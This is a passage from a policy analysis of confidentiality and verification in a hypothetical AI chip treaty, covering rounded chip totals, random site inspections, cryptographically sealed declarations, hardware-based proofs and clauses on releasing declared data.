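Suppose a state publishes exact chip totals, which rise from 3.2 million to 3.6 million in six months. Over the same period, satellite images show one new data center with equipment for about 600 megawatts of power. Assume each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, twice the 700 watts of an H100, to allow for cooling and other equipment. The site could then power about 430,000 chips (600,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW).

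The two figures support each other, and together they suggest that nearly all of the 400,000 new chips are in the new building. Anyone with a satellite image can now estimate a number that the scheme keeps confidential. Either figure alone would reveal little, because the building could be half empty and the chips could be spread across older sites.

The match is not proof, because the new site could hold 250,000 chips, with the other 150,000 elsewhere. The estimate also depends on how much power each chip needs. The building could hold 600,000 chips at one kilowatt each, but only 300,000 at two kilowatts each.

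A mismatch would also be informative. If the total had risen by only 100,000, the building would probably be mostly empty, or its chips would have replaced older ones. A rise of 900,000 would mean about 470,000 chips had gone elsewhere, and foreign analysts would start looking for them.

If the state hid this number from the public, the rival government would lose nothing, because it would still receive the number of chips at each site. A leak would mainly help third countries and the owner's competitors, much as the missile totals helped outside analysts.

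The state could defend against this by rounding its totals to the nearest 500,000, so that it would publish 3 million and then 3.5 million. The true increase could be anything from almost zero to almost a million, so the published totals would no longer confirm the satellite estimate. Citizens could not tell a small expansion from a very large one in any single half-year, but they could still follow the long-term trend. If the state had 12 million chips five years later, the rounding error of up to 250,000 would be at most about 2 percent of the total.

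The rounding unit has to be larger than the biggest site. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would leave the increase between 300,000 and 500,000, which hides very little. As data centers grow, the parties would have to increase the unit.

Wide ranges, like those chemical plants declare, hide more but give the public less information. If the state declared only that it had between 3 and 10 million chips, and its stock doubled every year, the declaration could stay the same for almost 21 months. When the stock entered the next range, readers would learn that it had just passed 10 million.

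Delay gives the public an exact figure, but too late to influence decisions about what to build. It also protects plans better than existing sites, because most of the same chips are probably still there a year after a building opens, so the calculation still works. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, which is why the scheme waits three years before releasing exact totals. Publishing a rounded figure first and the exact one later seems the best compromise, because the public can follow the trend now and check the details eventually.

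### How private detail makes checking possible

A confidential site list gives inspectors a separate claim to test at each building, which a national total does not. Suppose the invented state declares 12 sites, and two of the entries are false because the buildings contain far more chips than it declared. Suppose also that inspectors choose three sites at random and that a visit always exposes a false entry. Of the 220 ways to choose three sites from 12, 120 include only accurately declared sites, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 120/220, or about 45 percent.

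Six visits raise the chance of finding a false entry to 77 percent. If the inspectors make three visits every six months, choosing from all 12 sites each time, they have about a 91 percent chance of finding one within two years. The state could correct the entries before then, but only by removing the extra chips or declaring them.

Random samples can also work for much larger collections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one in a thousand of a data center's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing false entries, whether the data center keeps a million records or a billion.

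Inspectors might not recognize a false entry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners may be able to forge the serial numbers on chips and racks. This 2026 study suggests checking serial numbers first, then using a cryptographic key to verify a chip's identity while it is running. It also proposes live video inspections with cameras that record the place and time and carry their own digital certificates. These methods are meant for American checks on exported chips. A rival could use them at sites it is not allowed to enter, but the host would still control what was outside the camera's view.

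Inspectors who visit listed sites at random can't find a thirteenth site that the state left off the list. Satellites would probably reveal a large one, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

### Sealed declarations

A state might accept visits to three sites without wanting to hand over the addresses of all 12. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) used cryptography to design a declaration that a state completes at the start but reveals one entry at a time. They had North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if talks failed.

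The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the text, or find two texts with the same hash. For the 12 AI sites, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each site, with its address, owner and number of chips, and adds a long random number to each entry.
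2. It calculates the hash of each entry.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs, calculates the hash of each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left.
4. It gives the final hash to the other state on the day the declaration is due.
5. The inspectors choose three entries, without knowing what is in them.
6. The state hands over the text and random number for each of the three, along with the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.
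7. The inspectors repeat the calculation. If they get the same final hash, the state has not changed the entries since it made the declaration, and they can visit the sites to see whether the entries are true.

The other hashes reveal nothing about the unopened sites. If the state adds four blank entries to make 16, it needs to supply only four hashes to open any one site.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival that knew everything in an entry except the number of chips could calculate the hash for every number up to a million and see which one matched. With a long random number in the entry, the rival would have far too many combinations to try.

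#### Finding a site that is not on the list

To deal with undeclared sites, Philippe and colleagues divided a map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, one for each minute of latitude and longitude. Every point gets an entry, and they expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the entries would record that nothing is there.

If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included the site. If it did, inspectors would visit later to confirm the entry. If it did not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. North Korea could not add the site after being asked, so it would have a reason to make the list complete from the start.

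The United States and China are much larger, and each would need a few million points at this resolution. An ordinary computer could hash that many points quickly.

A state can also reveal an entry in stages. In the North Korean example, the state would first reveal the type and location of a site, and later, perhaps just before an inspection, the number of warheads and missiles there. In an AI declaration, a state could similarly give the address first and the number of chips on the day of the visit.

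In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues consider letting states declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, but worry that states would use the extra time to hide chips. Requiring each state to seal its whole list on the first day and open it in stages would help, because the state could not then drop the smaller sites without being caught in a lie once inspectors asked about them.

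#### Who chooses the entries

North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites that are already known. Philippe and colleagues accept that this may be necessary, but point out that random selection would give the United States more confidence. If the invented state could choose which three sites to open, it would pick sites it had declared truthfully, and the 45 percent chance of finding a false entry would fall to zero.

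Each side might also suspect the other of manipulating the draw. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests using public random number generators, which neither side controls. In its example, a state that has promised to limit its silo-based missiles uses such a generator to choose which silos to show to satellites as empty. An AI treaty could draw site numbers in the same way, but satellites can't see chips inside a building, so inspectors or cameras would have to count them.

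#### What sealed entries can still reveal

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Philippe and Glaser, 2017) proposed sealing warhead inventories, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) developed the idea further. Each warhead gets a "passport", a chain of sealed records of every move, repair and change of status. The other side can ask to open a single field, such as the location, without seeing the rest. The research team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

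An opened record can give away a sealed one. For example, if an opened record shows that a warhead was repaired in Texas, and the rules require a separate record for transport, the sealed record before it must also place the warhead in Texas. AI declarations would have the same weakness. If inspectors open a site's September entry and know that no chips have arrived or left since March, they also learn the number for March. If they have opened the entries for 11 of the 12 sites, they can work out the twelfth by subtracting from an exact national total.

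Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could reduce the need to open entries. Perry and Zhukov use one for every update to show that the change follows the treaty's rules. In their example, a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the permitted travel time, so Russia can't produce the usual proof and has to declare an exception and explain it.

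The hypothetical state could use a similar proof to show that its 12 sealed figures add up to between 3.25 and 3.75 million. The public could then check that the rounded total matches the confidential declaration without seeing data on any site. The state could also publish a sealed version of the exact total immediately and open it three years later to show that it had not altered the figure.

None of this ensures that the original entries are true, because a state can seal false figures and then prove that they add up. Perry and Zhukov rely on two facts: both governments already keep accurate warhead databases for their own safety, and a false second set would be risky to maintain. Data center owners presumably keep good records of their expensive equipment too, but inspectors would still have to visit.

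The two sides must also trust the hash function. Perry and Zhukov run each text through an American function and a Russian one and join the results, so that a cheater would have to break both to alter an entry. This method protects secrecy less well, because a flaw in either function might expose the text. Philippe and colleagues mention more complex combinations that keep all the necessary properties as long as one function is sound. They also suggest sealing the declarations again if doubts arise about a function. That would prevent later changes, but the rival would still have the old hashes and could try to break them.

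### What hardware-based proofs could add

Inspectors can check a sealed chip count by visiting the building, but they can't check a training run that way because it leaves little to see once it is over. Proofs produced by the hardware itself might help.

Some processors have an enclave, a protected area designed to hide its contents even from the computer's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an enclave could protect both sides in a safety test. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. As the software loads, the chip calculates the software's hash and signs a report of it with the key. Each side compares the reported hash with that of the software it has approved, and hands over its data only if they match. Each side also includes a new random number in its request for a report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

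An American developer could then supply a model and Chinese testers could supply questions, without either seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something like "pass" or "fail", which leaves the testers little room to extract secrets through their questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In a treaty, these tests could make the safety test field much more credible, because a rival would not have to take the developer's word for the result.

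Chips could also sign certificates for training runs, confirming which code and data produced a model. Scher and Thiergart describe how servers around the world could confirm a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds. A chip can't answer faster than a signal can reach it and return, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

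These proofs depend on the chips being secure, and the inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues cite Intel figures showing that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technology in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on it for AI chips. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing, and some flaws can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing the invented state's 3.6 million chips would cost $108 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

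In *Part III* of their study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest ways for rivals to trust the same device. Two security processors, one made by each side, could check every operation, and the device would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the added cost from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they consider tolerable.

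Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. They would place a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the rival, while the owner kept the traffic. A simple optical splitter would let the owner see exactly what the rival received. The rival could later choose hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

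The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. This is more useful for a company that serves customers over the internet than for a military laboratory that could train a model and use it in the same building. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Training across many groups of chips requires moving far more data between them than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. Such a group could generate text but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit might eventually become less effective if better training methods reduce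 the data that must pass between groups.

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that developing robust monitoring features inside chips would take another two to five years. An agreement signed before those features are ready could verify the number of chips reasonably well, but declarations about training runs would depend much more on trust.

### The clauses a drafter must choose

#### The default when the parties disagree

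The treaty could keep information secret unless both sides agree to release it, as New START did. States would probably declare more under this rule, and a mistake would do less harm, because a government can still release information it kept secret but can't retract what it has published. The drawback is that either side could block a release without giving a reason.

Alternatively, the treaty could provide for the release of information after a fixed period. The public would then know what to expect, and a government that wanted secrecy would have to argue for it during the negotiations. But a state that feared automatic release might refuse to declare anything sensitive.

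A third option is to release data after a delay unless its owner objects. START I did this for some notifications, but an objection could block release indefinitely. An AI treaty could make objections expire after two years unless the owner renewed them with a reason. For the scheme above, it makes sense to keep site data secret by default, release the totals automatically, and release training-run data after a delay unless the owner objects.

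#### The right to publish one's own data

If a treaty lets each government publish its own declaration, each can inform its citizens without a rival's permission. The United States used this right for a decade under New START. The right also makes it harder for a government to blame the treaty for secrecy it prefers anyway.

The case against letting each state publish its own data is stronger for AI than for missiles, because one country's figures can help outsiders estimate another's. If analysts know roughly how many advanced chips the world's factories have sold, an exact American figure narrows the range of possible Chinese totals. A compromise would let each state publish its own data except for a short list of protected items.

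The treaty must also define whose data it is when a company owns a data center abroad. The simplest rule would give the state that declared the site the right to publish the data.

#### Access for legislators

The treaty could include no rule on legislators' access to a rival's confidential declarations and leave the decision to each government. This is the easiest option to negotiate, but it lets a government withhold the declarations from the people who are supposed to oversee the agreement.

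Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies, which commonly forbid a recipient to pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. They note that the rule may apply even to oversight bodies. This could also create a problem, because China could stop Congress from seeing Chinese declarations. A drafter who adopted the rule would need to name legislators as permitted recipients.

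Giving all members of Congress access is fairest if they all vote on the treaty or its budget. Limiting access to a few committees reduces the risk of leaks, but other members then have to rely on their colleagues' judgment. China might also object to full access because its data would go to hundreds of American politicians while American data went to a handful of Chinese officials. It would probably be easier to agree on showing the site list only to committees and giving every member a written assessment of compliance.

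#### The treatment of companies

A treaty could require a company's consent before its government declared anything about it. Companies would cooperate more willingly, and the government would face fewer lawsuits. But refusals would leave gaps in the declaration, and the rival government would not know whether a gap protected a trade secret or hid a violation.

The government could instead declare the data without the company's consent but give it notice. The list would be complete, but companies would have to rely on a foreign state's promises of secrecy. The two rules can apply to different tiers. Companies would have no veto over the confidential tier, which needs to be complete, but they could object before anything about them became public. Their objections would remove some detail from the public tier without reducing what inspectors receive.

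#### Duties after suspension or expiry

An AI treaty could specify whether the duty of secrecy outlasts the agreement, which New START left open. Ending the duty when the treaty expires would let historians and citizens see what the two governments had known, but states would probably declare less.

Confidentiality for a fixed period, such as five years, would suit chip counts, which soon go out of date, while permanent secrecy would suit the addresses of military sites. A duty to return or destroy the data is less safe than it sounds, because neither side could be sure the other had not kept a copy.

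The treaty needs a separate rule for suspension. If one side stops sending data, the other will want to stop too, and the treaty could allow that. But the duty to protect data already exchanged should continue during a suspension, since otherwise either state could suspend the treaty and then publish its rival's site list.

Sealed declarations would make all these promises matter less, because a state could not leak entries it had never opened, but this protection would weaken over time. If inspectors opened the entries for three of the 12 sites at random every six months, they would have seen about eight after two years.

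Sealing also disadvantages the state that keeps its promises. When Russia stopped sending data in 2023, the United States still had a complete declaration of Russian forces from the previous September. If Russia had sealed that declaration and opened only a quarter of it, American analysts would have had much less information.
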